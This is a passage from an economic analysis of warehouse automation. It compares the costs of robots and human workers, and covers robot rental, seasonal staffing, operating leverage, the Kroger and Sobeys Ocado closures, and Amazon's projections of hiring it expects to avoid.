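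The saving on recruitment alone could be large at a company like Amazon. If a worker who stays eight months costs an extra $2.25 an hour to recruit and train, halving departures saves about $1.13 an hour, which is more than the raise costs. At the sector's 48% turnover, halving departures would save only 36 cents an hour. This suggests that raising pay can be an alternative to buying robots, and that it works best in warehouses where high turnover makes robots look most attractive.

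Amazon raised pay by $1 an hour for eligible staff in September 2026, at a cost of more than $1.5 billion (Madan, 2026, *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour*). That brought average pay to nearly $24 an hour, or more than $32 with benefits. The raise is a little over 4%, not far above the 3.4% yearly rise in the cost of employing transport and material-moving workers, so much of it may only have kept Amazon level with other employers. Walmart still pays its warehouse and other supply-chain staff more, with an average of $27.50 an hour and a starting wage of $24.75 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon increases minimum starting hourly wage for full-time core operations employees*). It is unclear whether Amazon can fill its jobs at lower pay or whether higher turnover offsets the savings.

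If Amazon's next worker costs $32 an hour with benefits, plus $2.67 in raises for other workers and $2.25 for recruiting and training, the total is about $37 an hour. At that cost, the UPS robot would break even at about 2,890 hours a year, compared with 3,330 at $32. This estimate is probably close to the most favorable one for the robot on these numbers, because it assumes that higher pay makes nobody more productive and that turnover is as high as in 2020.

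### Renting a robot

Under **robots as a service**, a warehouse rents robots for a monthly or per-item fee instead of buying them. The provider usually maintains the robots, and it takes them back when the contract ends. The warehouse doesn't have to pay $300,000 upfront for each robot, but the fee has to cover the provider's purchase price, interest and upkeep.

The shorter the minimum term, the more the provider risks. If a provider were sure of renting out the UPS robot for all seven years of its life, it could charge $106,600 a year, or about $8,900 a month, and earn 10% on its money. If the customer commits for only three years and nobody rents the robot afterwards, the provider must recover the whole $300,000 in those three years, which means charging $165,600 a year. If there is an even chance of renting it out for the other four years at $106,600, the provider can charge $136,100.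 The customer then pays $29,500 a year more, or 28%, for the right to give the robot back early. A real provider would also add its selling costs and profit.

That charge can be worth paying for a logistics company with a three-year client contract and no other use for the robot. Buying the machine would cost the company $165,600 a year, compared with $136,100 for renting it. Renting reduces the total risk here because the provider has more places to send the robot than the logistics company does. A retailer that expects to run the same dock for seven years would be paying for protection it doesn't need.

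Renting makes equipment a variable cost only if another customer can use it afterward. A provider can collect a mobile robot and send it to another building within weeks. A provider that rented out racks, cranes and conveyors fitted to one warehouse would have to charge almost their full price over the first contract.

One example is GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses. In June 2024, after a trial in late 2023, it announced a multi-year contract to rent Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged robot (GXO, 2024). The Digit robots lift containers off mobile robots and put them on conveyors in GXO's warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx, outside Atlanta, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement*. The companies describe the contract as the first humanoid robot rental of its kind.

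Renting suits GXO, whose need for a robot may end when a client leaves. It also leaves Agility with much of the risk that a new type of machine becomes outdated. But during a multi-year contract, the cost is probably about as fixed for GXO as if it had bought the robots. The fee does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much GXO pays for the option to stop renting.

### Extra robots for the busy season

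A rental contract can also let a warehouse add robots for a few weeks before Christmas. That would make robots much more like temporary staff, but the provider has to own the robots all year. If the provider could rent out an extra robot for only two months, it would have to charge about $53,300 a month to recover the robot's $106,600 cost. A robot that works three shifts runs about 500 hours a month, so the customer would pay $107 an hour for work that a person does for $30.

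To match the $30 worker, the provider needs to rent out the extra robot at full use for at least seven months of the year. It could do so by serving customers with different busy seasons, such as garden suppliers and toy shops. It could also keep old robots for busy seasons, since they have already earned back their price. If most of its customers are online retailers with the same December peak, neither approach is likely to supply enough robots for all of them, and some will have to hire people.

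### Paying by the item

Per-item pricing looks like the closest match to an hourly wage, because a warehouse that handles no boxes should pay nothing, but the provider has good reason to require a minimum charge. Without one, the provider would carry all the risk of low volume and have no control over how much the customer sells.

Suppose a robot provider charges 5 cents to unload a box, the same as unloading by hand, and requires the customer to pay for at least 2 million boxes a year. Above 2 million, the customer's cost rises with each box. Below that, the cost is fixed at $100,000, so a customer that handles only 1 million boxes pays 10 cents a box.

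Staffing agencies offer a similar service for labour. They recruit and screen workers and include the expense in an hourly charge, so the warehouse pays nothing up front and the agency bears the loss when someone leaves after a week. In both cases, a firm can pay someone else to turn its fixed costs into variable ones, but the fixed cost of a robot is much larger than that of a new recruit.

### What happens when the work halves

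The difference is clearest when a firm plans for 4,000 hours of unloading a year but receives only enough boxes for 2,000. The table compares two full-time workers, who each cost $3,000 to recruit, with the UPS robot under three arrangements. It assumes that a worker and the robot each unload 600 boxes an hour, and it leaves out supervision and mistakes.

| | Yearly cost at 4,000 hours | Yearly cost at 2,000 hours | Change |
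| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hourly workers | $126,000 | $66,000 | −48% |
| Robot, bought | $106,600 | $106,600 | 0% |
| Robot, rented for three years at a fixed fee | $136,100 | $136,100 | 0% |
| Robot, rented at 5 cents a box with a 2 million minimum | $120,000 | $100,000 | −17% |

The bought robot's cost is slightly less fixed than the table suggests, since a robot that works less should need fewer repairs. If half of its $45,000 upkeep depended on use, halving the hours would save about $11,000, or 11%, still far less than the 48% saving on the workers.

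The gap narrows over several years. A customer can return a rented robot when the contract ends, and an owner can decide not to replace a worn-out one. Labour adjusts more slowly than the table implies if the firm can't cut hours and doesn't want to lay people off, but the firm can still stop replacing workers who leave. At the sector's quit rate of 2.2% a month, a warehouse that stopped hiring would take about two and a half years to shrink by half. At the 3% a week that Amazon was losing, including dismissals, it would take about five months. High turnover therefore makes labour costs more variable, though it also makes each hour of labour more expensive.

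## How do firms divide work between robots and people when demand rises and falls?

Many swings in warehouse work are predictable because they come at the same time every year. Sicurella (2026), in *UPS rolls out new shipping option for high-value or sensitive deliveries*, reports that UPS's daily package deliveries can nearly double in the holiday season. A firm that knows this in advance can buy enough robots for the steady work and hire people for the rest.

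### Adding robots one at a time

A firm can find the cheapest mix by considering one robot at a time. The first robot is busy whenever the warehouse is open. Each additional robot works only when demand is higher, so it gets fewer hours than the one before. The firm should add robots until the last one's annualised cost equals the loaded wage times the hours it would work in a year.

Let F be the annualised cost of a robot, W the loaded wage, and H(k) the hours a year in which the warehouse needs at least k workers. If a robot does the work of one person, robot number k adds F to the yearly bill and saves W × H(k) in wages. It is worth buying if

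W × H(k) > F

H(k) never rises as k grows, so if one robot fails this test, every later robot fails too. For the UPS robot, with F at $106,600 and W at $30, the cut-off is the same break-even point of about 3,550 hours, but the firm now applies it to each robot separately instead of to the warehouse as a whole.

A hypothetical warehouse runs three shifts a day, five days a week, for 50 weeks, or 6,000 hours a year. It always needs 100 workers on each shift. It needs 40 more in the busier half of the year, and another 60 in the five weeks before Christmas.

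| Work | Workers per shift | Hours a year | Yearly wages for one place on every shift | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year-round | 100 | 6,000 | $180,000 | Robot |
| Busier half of the year | 40 | 3,000 | $90,000 | Person |
| Holiday weeks | 60 | 600 | $18,000 | Person |

The firm should buy 100 robots. Any other number costs more:

| Robots | Cost of robots | Cost of labour | Total |
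| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $22.7 million | $22.7 million |
| 100 | $10.7 million | $4.7 million | $15.3 million |
| 140 | $14.9 million | $1.1 million | $16.0 million |
| 200 | $21.3 million | $0 | $21.3 million |

A firm that compared only all-robot and all-human operations would overspend by about $6 million a year. It would buy 200 robots because they cost $1.4 million a year less than an all-human workforce.

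Counting supervision raises the cut-off to 4,440 hours, but the best number of robots here stays the same because the cut-off is still between 3,000 and 6,000. In a warehouse where demand rose more gradually, the best number of robots would shift with every change in cost.

### The same rule for power stations

Electricity companies face the same problem. A nuclear plant costs a great deal to build and little to run, so its owner runs it nearly all year. A simple gas turbine is cheap to build but burns expensive fuel, so its owner starts it only when demand is high.

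In an invented example, each kilowatt of capacity costs $300 a year in a nuclear plant and $100 a year in a gas turbine, and each kilowatt-hour costs 2 cents to generate in the nuclear plant and 8 cents in the turbine. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity costs $200 more a year but saves 6 cents for every hour it runs, so it is cheaper for any demand that lasts more than about 3,330 hours a year. Hourly workers are like the turbine in that they cost a firm almost nothing up front but $30 for each hour they work.

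Electricity is expensive to store, but a warehouse can do some of its work early. The extra work in the busier half of the year is 120,000 hours. If the firm could spread all of it over the whole year, for instance by receiving and shelving stock in the quiet months, 20 robots could do it for $2.1 million, compared with $3.6 million for 40 workers per shift. In practice the firm could move only part of the work, because next-day orders can't be shifted to another month.

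### As robots get cheaper, the remaining work becomes more seasonal

If a robot's annualised cost fell from about $106,600 to below $90,000, robots would also take over the 40 places in the busier half of the year, for a total of 140. That cut-off corresponds to a purchase price of about $253,000, 16% below what UPS apparently paid. At today's robot price, a loaded wage above $35.50 an hour would have the same effect. Amazon's next full-time worker may already cost about $37 an hour, including recruiting and raises for other staff.

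The 60 holiday places are much harder to automate. A robot would have to cost less than $18,000 a year, which means a price of about $51,000, a sixth of the UPS figure. At $106,600 a year, a robot that worked only in the holiday weeks would cost $178 an hour. Even if an hour of unloading costs UPS $50, people would do the holiday work for $30,000 a place. Renting wouldn't help much unless the provider had other customers for the robots for the rest of the year.

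| Robots | Hours worked by robots | Hours worked by people | Holiday work as a share of people's hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 756,000 | 5% |
| 100 | 600,000 | 156,000 | 23% |
| 140 | 720,000 | 36,000 | 100% |

With 140 robots, this warehouse would employ nobody year-round to move goods, though some people would still supervise and repair the machines. Cheaper robots therefore change the kind of jobs available as well as the number.

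### What it costs to staff a peak

The $30 hourly cost of a holiday worker is only a rough figure. With three shifts a day, each holiday position needs three people, who each work 200 hours over the five weeks. If it costs $3,000 to recruit and train each of them, as in the earlier example, that adds $15 to the cost of each hour worked.

But seasonal workers earn less than permanent staff. Amazon pays them an average of $20 an hour, according to *Amazon to Hire Over 300,000 for the Holidays* (2026), which restates a company announcement. If payroll taxes and insurance add 10%, a seasonal worker costs about $37 an hour including recruitment. A holiday position then costs $22,200 instead of $18,000, which is still far below the cost of a robot.

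Seasonal staff will become a little more expensive for Amazon from January 2027, when it will start offering those who work at least 30 hours a week health coverage from their first day.

An old robot whose purchase price the firm has already recovered comes closer to the seasonal worker in cost. If half of its $45,000 upkeep depends on use, keeping it for 600 hours of work a year would cost about $24,750, or $41 an hour. That is still slightly more than the seasonal worker would cost, so a firm might do better to scrap the robot than to keep it for Christmas.

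Overtime is often the easiest way to cover a peak, but automation leaves fewer people to work it. Without robots, the example warehouse would have about 360 full-time staff. If each worked ten extra hours a week, they would cover half of the 7,200 extra hours needed in each holiday week, and the firm would need 90 temporary workers for the rest. With 100 robots, only about 60 full-time staff would remain. Their overtime would cover 8% of the extra hours, and the firm would need 165 temporary workers, nearly twice as many as without robots.

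The calculation also assumes that people can step in wherever a robot would have worked. They can at a truck dock, where staff can open another door and unload by hand. But in a fulfilment centre with shelf-carrying robots, pickers can't walk into the robots' area and take goods off the shelves. Extra staff help only if the building has spare picking stations and enough robots to supply them. A firm may therefore have to install more robots than the rule gives, or send the overflow to another building.

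### Amazon's plan for Stone Mountain

Amazon's plan for its fulfilment centre in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, also combines more robots with more temporary staff, according to internal documents reported by The New York Times in October 2025. In Central Florida Public Media's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025), the Times reporter Karen Weise describes the company's wider aim of automating 75% of its operations.

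Amazon's Stone Mountain warehouse had about 4,000 workers. Amazon projected that, with new robots, the warehouse would handle 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer workers and rely more on temporary staff. Amazon told the Times that the final head count could change.

If 70% of the workers handle 110% of the items, each handles about 57% more. The gain would probably be smaller, because 1,200 is the largest cut Amazon expected. If it cut only 600 jobs, items per worker would rise by 29%. If the 2,800 workers remaining after the full cut don't include temporary staff, and temporary staff do the work of 200 full-time employees, the gain is 47%.

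Stone Mountain is already heavily automated, so any such gain would come on top of what its existing robots save. The Atlanta newspaper AJC reports that the building opened in 2020 as the first in Georgia with Amazon's robotics technology and handles about 600,000 packages a day, and more during the holidays. The local television station WSB-TV describes 20 miles of conveyor belts and robots that work around the clock.

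The rule predicts this greater reliance on temporary staff when robots take over more of the steady work, but Amazon could also be using temporary staff only during the changeover. If it stopped replacing people who left, Stone Mountain would lose 1,200 of its 4,000 workers in about nine months at the sector's 4% monthly turnover, or in about 12 weeks at Amazon's earlier rate of 3% a week. Temporary workers could fill the gaps until the new robots were running, and Amazon would not have to lay anyone off. Monthly staffing figures for the building would help to separate the two explanations, because temporary hiring for peaks would recur every year.

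Amazon disputes the idea that robots shrink a building's workforce. When Fortune (2025) asked about a hypothetical warehouse with 1,000 employees, an interviewee speaking for the company's side said it "could have a thousand [employees] or more" as robots spread. In this account, robots let the building process more orders, which creates more errors and odd cases for people to handle, as well as jobs repairing the robots. That could happen, but at Stone Mountain the number of items would have to grow by 57% to keep all 4,000 workers busy at the projected productivity, and Amazon projected growth of only 10%.

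### Amazon's holiday hiring

If people mostly cover the peaks in demand, holiday hiring should stay high as robots spread. Amazon's planned holiday hiring in the United States rose from 250,000 people in 2025 to more than 300,000 in 2026, according to the company. CBS News' *Amazon says it will hire 300,000 workers for seasonal jobs this year* (2026) confirms that the 2026 figure covers only the United States.

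Both numbers include full-time and part-time roles as well as temporary ones, and many of the recruits probably replace people who leave. At the sector's turnover rate, a workforce of one million, roughly the size of Amazon's in the United States, needs about 90,000 recruits over ten weeks to stay the same size. If turnover were 3% a week, it would need 300,000. Peak demand may therefore account for much less of the hiring than the announcements suggest.

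The 20% increase is large compared with the expected growth in sales. The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites an Adobe forecast that Americans will spend 6.7% more online in November and December than a year earlier. Part of the difference may be because UPS has cut its deliveries for Amazon by about two million packages a day since early 2025. Amazon presumably now delivers many of those packages itself and needs people to sort and load them in delivery stations that are still mostly manual.

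Other firms show no such increase. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas expected seasonal hiring by logistics and warehouse companies to be about flat in 2026. With online spending growing, that would mean slightly fewer seasonal workers per dollar of sales. The cause could be automation, more overtime or a larger permanent workforce, and hiring plans alone can't show which.

### Are automated buildings more flexible?

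UPS's finance chief, Brian Dykes, said in the *Q2 2026 United Parcel Service Inc Earnings Call* (2026) that automated hubs, where machines sort parcels on their way between trucks, can "add throughput much faster" than conventional ones. He added that the network was also getting better at scaling down, even from one day to the next. This seems to contradict the rule that people are the flexible part of the workforce.

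Much of the contradiction disappears if the hubs' machines are idle for part of the week. The 100 robots in the example are idle at weekends. If the firm ran them for all 48 weekend hours during the holiday weeks, they would add 4,800 hours of work a week, two-thirds of the extra hours needed. The firm would pay only for electricity, supervision and some wear, and it would need 60 temporary workers instead of 180 if nobody worked overtime. A conventional hub would have to find staff for all of those hours. Automated hubs can therefore handle a peak more easily as long as their machines have idle time. Once the machines run around the clock, UPS has to buy more of them or hire people.

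UPS's figures give Dykes some support, because the company expected its automated buildings to take their usual share of the holiday surge. Management forecast that they would handle 66% of packages in the last quarter of 2025, according to the investor site StockStory (2025). That is almost exactly on the trend between the 64% reported for mid-2025 and the 68.5% reported a year later (Supply Chain Dive, 2026). If UPS had planned to rely on conventional buildings for its overflow, the forecast should have been lower. The automated buildings must therefore have had spare capacity in the quieter months, which UPS had also paid for.

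Automation should help least when demand falls, because a sorting machine costs nearly as much on a quiet day as on a busy one. But a company with a network of warehouses can move work between them. On a quiet day, UPS could send most packages through its automated hubs and shorten shifts at the conventional ones. Dykes didn't say whether UPS does this. If it does, the savings would still come from labour, and they would shrink as UPS automated its remaining buildings.

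Other changes at UPS make it hard to tell how much automation has helped. Dykes also credited "a much more manageable peak with a more stable set of customers", and dropping two million Amazon packages a day has presumably flattened the peak. StockStory reported that UPS expected automation to reduce its need for seasonal workers, vehicles and leased equipment, but the evidence on hiring is mixed. KSL's *UPS to cut holiday hiring for second straight year* (2026) puts the 2026 target at 100,000, about 9% fewer than in 2025, while The Straits Times describes more than 100,000 as roughly in line with previous years. Even a 9% cut could be due to the lost Amazon volume. Seasonal hires at UPS also include drivers and their helpers, whom sorting machines don't replace.

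Dykes's argument is stronger for surges that a firm can't foresee. Recruiting and training people takes weeks, so a hub with idle machines can respond to a sudden rush that a conventional hub would miss. In Fortune (2026), he advised firms to "anticipate the unknown" and keep some capacity in reserve. A firm can apply the rule to this case by replacing the loaded wage with what it loses when work goes undone, such as refunds for late parcels and customers who leave. For a surge of 600 hours every year, a spare robot is worth buying if each missing hour of labour would cost the firm more than $178. If the surge comes only every other year, the threshold doubles to about $355.

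## What happens when an automated warehouse does not get the volume it was built for?

A firm that buys robots for its steady work keeps paying for idle machines if that work never arrives or doesn't last. The loss can be much larger than the saving the firm hoped for. Kroger, the largest grocery chain in the United States, took a charge of about $2.6 billion in 2025 after its robotic warehouses fell short of its expectations.

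### How fixed costs magnify a shortfall

**Operating leverage** is the degree to which profit rises and falls faster than volume because many costs are fixed. Suppose two logistics companies each plan to handle 10 million items a year and charge their customers $1 an item. One runs a manual warehouse with fixed costs of $2 million a year and a variable cost of 70 cents an item. The other runs an automated warehouse with fixed costs of $6 million a year and a variable cost of 25 cents an item.

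| Items handled in the year | Manual warehouse's profit | Automated warehouse's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 million | $1.6 million | $3.0 million |
| 10 million (as planned) | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 million | −$0.5 million | −$2.25 million |

A simple ratio measures the effect:

operating leverage = (revenue − variable costs) / profit

A 1% fall from the planned volume cuts the manual warehouse's profit by 3% and the automated one's by 5%. At these costs, the automated warehouse earns more than the manual one only above about 8.9 million items, or nearly nine-tenths of its planned volume.

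At half volume, the automated warehouse still earns $3.75 million more than its variable costs. If the company closed it and found no buyer for the robots, it would lose the full $6 million a year instead of $2.25 million. The company is therefore better off running the warehouse at a loss, at least until the robots wear out.

### Why waiting has value

An **irreversible investment** is spending that a firm cannot recover by selling the asset if the plan fails. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that the usual net present value rule can mislead a firm making such an investment. If the firm is unsure of the outcome and could wait, investing now gives up the chance to learn more before deciding. The firm should count the value of that chance as part of the cost of investing.

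Suppose a system costs 100 and will save either 18 or 4 a year forever, with equal odds, and the firm will learn which within a year. At 10% interest, a permanent saving is worth ten times its yearly amount, so the system is worth either 180 or 40. If the firm waits, it will buy the system only if the saving turns out to be 18.

Invest now: ½ × 180 + ½ × 40 − 100 = 10

Wait a year: ½ × (180 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 36

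Waiting is worth more than three times as much as investing now, even though investing now has a positive net present value and so passes the usual test for buying. Waiting saves the firm a loss of 60 if the news is bad, and if the news is good it only delays a gain of 80 by a year, which costs about 7.

The average saving would have to be about 21 a year, instead of 11, before buying at once became the better choice. That is a 21% return when the cost of capital is 10%. Dixit and Pindyck offer this as one reason firms demand returns well above their cost of capital, and it may explain some of the slow adoption of truck-unloading robots.

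In the example, waiting loses its advantage if the firm can resell the system after a year for at least 98 of the 100 it paid, which seems very unlikely for equipment built into one warehouse. Competition is a more realistic reason not to wait. If a rival took so many customers during the year that the good outcome saved only about 12 a year, waiting would be worth no more than buying now.

A firm that plans many sites can also build one first and learn from it. If twenty sites would all turn out alike, building one and deciding on the other nineteen a year later is worth about 700, compared with 200 for building them all at once.

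### Kroger's robotic warehouses

In 2018, Kroger agreed to build as many as 20 automated fulfilment centres with Ocado, a British company that runs an online supermarket and sells its warehouse technology to other grocers. Kroger opened only eight, according to Calcbench's *Two Tales of Disclosing Automation Costs* (2026). Ocado's robots fetch the groceries for each order by travelling on top of a large grid of stacked bins, and this grid is hard to move or resell.

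Kroger put its automated warehouses outside cities and had each one serve a wide area. Trucks took finished orders to "spokes", smaller buildings where workers moved them to delivery vans. The warehouse at Groveland, Florida, supplied Miami, and the one in Dallas supplied Austin and San Antonio, according to Value The Markets' *Kroger is closing 3 of its e-commerce fulfillment facilities*. Miami and San Antonio are each more than 200 miles from the warehouse that served them.

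In September 2023 Kroger paused the project to see whether the open sites would meet its benchmarks, Grocery Dive reported. The example above suggests that pausing was sensible, but Kroger might have paused sooner, since Groveland had been open for two years. In March 2024 Kroger announced that it would close its San Antonio spoke and its Miami and Austin spokes, which had been open for only about a year.

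Kroger then seemed to regain confidence. In mid-2024 it ordered new Ocado equipment for the warehouses, and less than a year before the closures it still planned to build more. Its chief executive, Rodney McMullen, left in March 2025 after an ethics investigation. That September, his interim successor, Ron Sargent, announced a review of every site.

On 18 November 2025, Kroger (2025) announced that it would close its robotic warehouses in Groveland, Pleasant Prairie (Wisconsin) and Frederick (Maryland) in January 2026. It also dropped plans for a site in Charlotte and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, according to Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*.

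The $2.6 billion charge includes the payment to Ocado. Kroger's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the American securities regulator, attributes the charge to the three closures and to "the rest of the automated fulfillment network not meeting financial expectations". Kroger therefore also marked down the value of warehouses that it kept. The final charge for the year was $2.5 billion, compared with an adjusted operating profit of $4.9 billion, according to Kroger's *Fourth Quarter Highlights*.

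Most of that money had already been spent by November 2025, so it should not have affected the decision, which should have depended on how much new money closing would cost and how much it would save. Kroger expected its changes to add about $400 million to online operating profit in 2026. If the closures alone produced that gain, it would cover the $350 million in less than 11 months.

The real payback is probably slower. Some of the gain should come from extra deliveries out of Kroger's stores, and some may be an accounting effect. Once a company has written down its equipment, it no longer deducts that part of the cost from later profits. If Kroger would otherwise have spread $2 billion of the charge over 15 years, its reported profit rises by about $133 million a year without saving any cash.

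The warehouses also took money that Kroger could have invested elsewhere. In Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Sargent said the company had invested too little in new stores because it had spent so much on areas like fulfilment centres. He planned to build 30% more new stores in 2026.

### Too few orders or poor robots?

Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, blamed the locations. He told Grocery Dive that too few people nearby placed orders and that drivers had to travel too far to reach them, so the centres didn't process enough orders to pay for the technology. Bisnow repeats a similar account from McMullen, who said the warehouses made picking and packing cheaper but Kroger lacked the scale to offset the extra cost of delivering from so far away.

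As an invented example, suppose the robots save $8 on picking an order, and a van with its driver costs $320 a day. If the van delivers 20 orders a day, delivery costs $16 an order. If customers live so far apart that it delivers only 12, delivery costs about $27 an order, and the extra $11 is more than the robots saved.

Customers also wanted their groceries sooner. Kroger's orders delivered within two hours grew more than 30% in the quarter before the closures, and its stores could deliver in as little as 30 minutes through companies such as Instacart and DoorDash. Kroger found that stores could fill delivery orders faster and more cheaply, according to the Associated Press report *Kroger closing automated fulfillment centers in Wisconsin, two other states* (Durbin, 2025).

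Kroger's online sales grew by 17% in the quarter of the write-down, but it could fill the additional orders from its more than 2,700 supermarkets, which it had already paid for. It had almost no stores in Florida, so it had to find new customers for the Groveland centre.

The best evidence that the robots work comes from Detroit. Kroger's warehouse there reached throughput 50% above its original design capacity, and Kroger ordered another module, or block of extra capacity, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Ocado delivers strong growth as technology solutions powers EBITDA surge*. Faulty machines would be unlikely to produce that result, although Detroit is presumably one of the better sites.

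Problems with the robots may still have contributed to the closures. Sargent said the three closed centres had missed operational as well as financial expectations, and Kroger's finance chief wanted the remaining ones to run more efficiently. Neither gave figures for individual sites. The public evidence fits a shortage of nearby orders much better than a failure of the machines, but it can't show how the closed warehouses performed day to day.

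### Sobeys leaves Alberta

Sobeys, a Canadian grocery chain, also signed with Ocado in 2018. It planned four centres, in the Toronto and Montreal areas, Calgary and Vancouver (Sagan, 2026, *Empire to close 2 Alberta e-commerce facilities immediately*). Its delivery service in Alberta, which includes Calgary, ran for about two and a half years from June 2023.

In January 2026 Sobeys' parent company, Empire, closed the Calgary centre and a smaller facility in Edmonton, and left the Vancouver site on hold. It wrote down C$750 million, according to The Canadian Press' *Sobeys parent company Empire shutters Voila grocery delivery in Alberta* (2026). Empire said the main reason was that Alberta's online grocery market was smaller and grew less than it had expected, and it did not complain about the robots. Its centres near Toronto and Montreal stayed open, and it said those operations were growing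 steadily.

Investors welcomed the decision, and Empire's shares rose by as much as 8% that morning. As with Kroger, the closed warehouses were in places with fewer orders, where customers could still get deliveries through a partner such as DoorDash.

Sobeys and Kroger both had to compensate Ocado. Ocado received £18 million for Calgary, where it lost £7 million a year in fees, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Ocado to lose another North American fulfilment centre*. That is about two and a half years of fees, similar to the charge a customer might face for returning a rented robot early. Kroger paid £260 million, and Ocado could also count £67 million that Kroger had paid in advance, according to interactive investor's *Why Ocado shares just crashed to 13-year low*.

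These payments raised Ocado's reported revenue. Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 54%, to £1,037 million, but by only 1% without the closures. The company's charge for depreciation and impairment rose from £174 million to £309 million, presumably in part because its equipment at the closed sites had lost its value.

### Where the same design has done better

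Britain is the best case for Ocado's warehouses. Ocado Retail, its online supermarket there, delivered 554,000 orders a week in the first half of its 2026 financial year, 12.8% more than a year earlier, according to Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026). Warehouse costs, including labour, were 5.7% of sales, or about £7 on the average order of £126.55. Items handled per hour of labour rose 11%.

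Those figures make automation look slightly better than it is. The 5.7% may leave out the fees that Ocado Retail pays for the technology. Ocado also reports a 5% margin for the retail business, but that is before depreciation, which normally includes much of the cost of machines. It excludes fees for Hatfield too, an older warehouse that Ocado Retail no longer uses but still pays for. The published figures imply that these fees were roughly £15 million in six months. On a stricter measure of profit before tax, Ocado Retail made £12 million on sales of £1.76 billion, compared with a loss of £17 million a year earlier.

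Ocado has also found new customers. In 2026 it agreed to help the British supermarket chain Asda develop its online business, starting in Ocado's 2027 financial year. In August, the Korean retailer Lotte opened its first Ocado centre (Peachey, 2026, *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea*).

A contract that Ocado Group (2026) announced in July addresses the problem Kroger had. An unnamed European retailer will move its existing online orders into a new centre, which it expects to open at just over half of capacity. The customer may be the Danish online grocer nemlig, which ISN Magazine's *Ocado and nemlig* (2026) described a month later as Ocado's latest European partner. At that volume, each order still carries almost twice the fixed cost it would in a full building. But the retailer already has those orders, which removes much of the uncertainty that makes waiting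 valuable.

Other retailers are still waiting. Neerman (2026) reported in *Ocado struggles with US expansion* that Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, said there was demand for the technology but that partners had to be willing to invest. Ocado has ended its exclusive contracts, including the one with Sobeys, so it can sell to other chains in the same countries, according to Creery and Linsell (2025).

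### The position at the end of 2026

Kroger kept five of its eight centres and still plans one in Phoenix, though it has delayed that site by two years, according to Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026). It says it will keep using automation where demand is dense, and it plans to test smaller systems inside busy stores. Fenyo doubts that these will be profitable except where many shoppers order online.

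Moving orders to stores has not hurt Kroger's online sales. They grew by 16% in the latest quarter, and online profitability improved, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026). Kroger has not published results for the centres it kept, so it is unclear whether any of them earns a return on what it cost.

Ocado had 23 centres by mid-2026, and orders through those outside Britain were growing by 27% a year. It expected six more to open over the next two to three years, according to AJ Bell's *Ocado backs cash flow view but shares slump after mixed half-year*. But excluding the closure payments, it used £147 million of cash in six months, and its shares fell to a 13-year low the day it reported those results. Ocado expects to bring in more cash than it spends in its 2027 financial year, which would be better evidence that the business works than a growing list of customers.

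### What a manual warehouse would have lost

A manual warehouse in Groveland would have had the same distant customers and slow deliveries. It would probably also have lost money on each order, perhaps more, because picking would have cost more. The large difference would have come when Kroger closed it.

In the earlier example of a warehouse with three shifts, 100 robots replaced 100 workers on each shift, or about 300 full-time jobs. The robots cost $30 million, while recruiting and training 300 people at $3,000 each costs $0.9 million. If the warehouse closed after a year and the firm sold the robots for half price, it would lose $15 million on them, more than sixteen times the cost of recruiting and training the workers. With either robots or workers, the firm would also owe severance pay and the rest of the lease.

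A rough version of the same comparison is possible for Kroger. Spread evenly over eight centres, the $2.6 billion comes to about $325 million each. A manual grocery warehouse of similar capacity might need 1,000 workers and cost $50 million to close, counting racks, cold rooms and the rest of the lease. With $3 million for recruiting and training, the loss would be about $53 million, a sixth as much. The $50 million is a guess, but the manual warehouse would still lose less unless the true figure were several times higher.

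A manual warehouse would also have been easier for Kroger to wind down. When it paused the project in September 2023, it could have stopped replacing workers who left, and at the sector's usual turnover the workforce would have shrunk by more than a third within a year. Dixit and Pindyck point out that irreversible spending makes firms slow to leave a market as well as slow to enter, because closing gives up the chance that business will improve. Kroger took more than two years after the pause to close warehouses.

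The workers would have borne part of the cost that Kroger avoided, by losing shifts and jobs. If orders had arrived as Kroger hoped, it would have kept paying people to pick each one in the manual warehouse, while the robots' cost per order would have fallen.

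## How much do Amazon and UPS expect to save, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Amazon and UPS have far more steady volume than Kroger's closed warehouses had, and both expect automation to save them billions of dollars. Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's expectations comes from leaked planning documents, while UPS gives investors a few company-wide averages. Simple arithmetic can show which of these figures are plausible, but not whether the companies will achieve the savings.

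### What the leaked Amazon documents project

Internal documents that The New York Times reported in October 2025 show that Amazon's robotics team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. That would save about 30 cents on each item Amazon picks, packs and delivers, according to the summary in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025). Entrepreneur reports an expected saving of $12.6 billion in labour costs from 2025 to 2027.

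Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers* describes a second projection, which runs to 2033. In 2024 executives told Amazon's board that automation could keep the American headcount steady while sales doubled. Amazon would then avoid hiring more than 600,000 workers.

All of these figures describe **avoided hiring**, meaning jobs a firm would have added without automation, not layoffs. These jobs never existed and can't be counted, so the figures depend on the firm's own estimate of how many people it would have needed without the robots. That estimate is the hardest part for an outsider to check.

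Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel said the documents gave "an incomplete and misleading picture", seemed to reflect one team's view and did not represent the company's overall hiring strategy. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, told the Times that the company has a record of putting savings from automation into new roles, such as those at its new rural delivery hubs.

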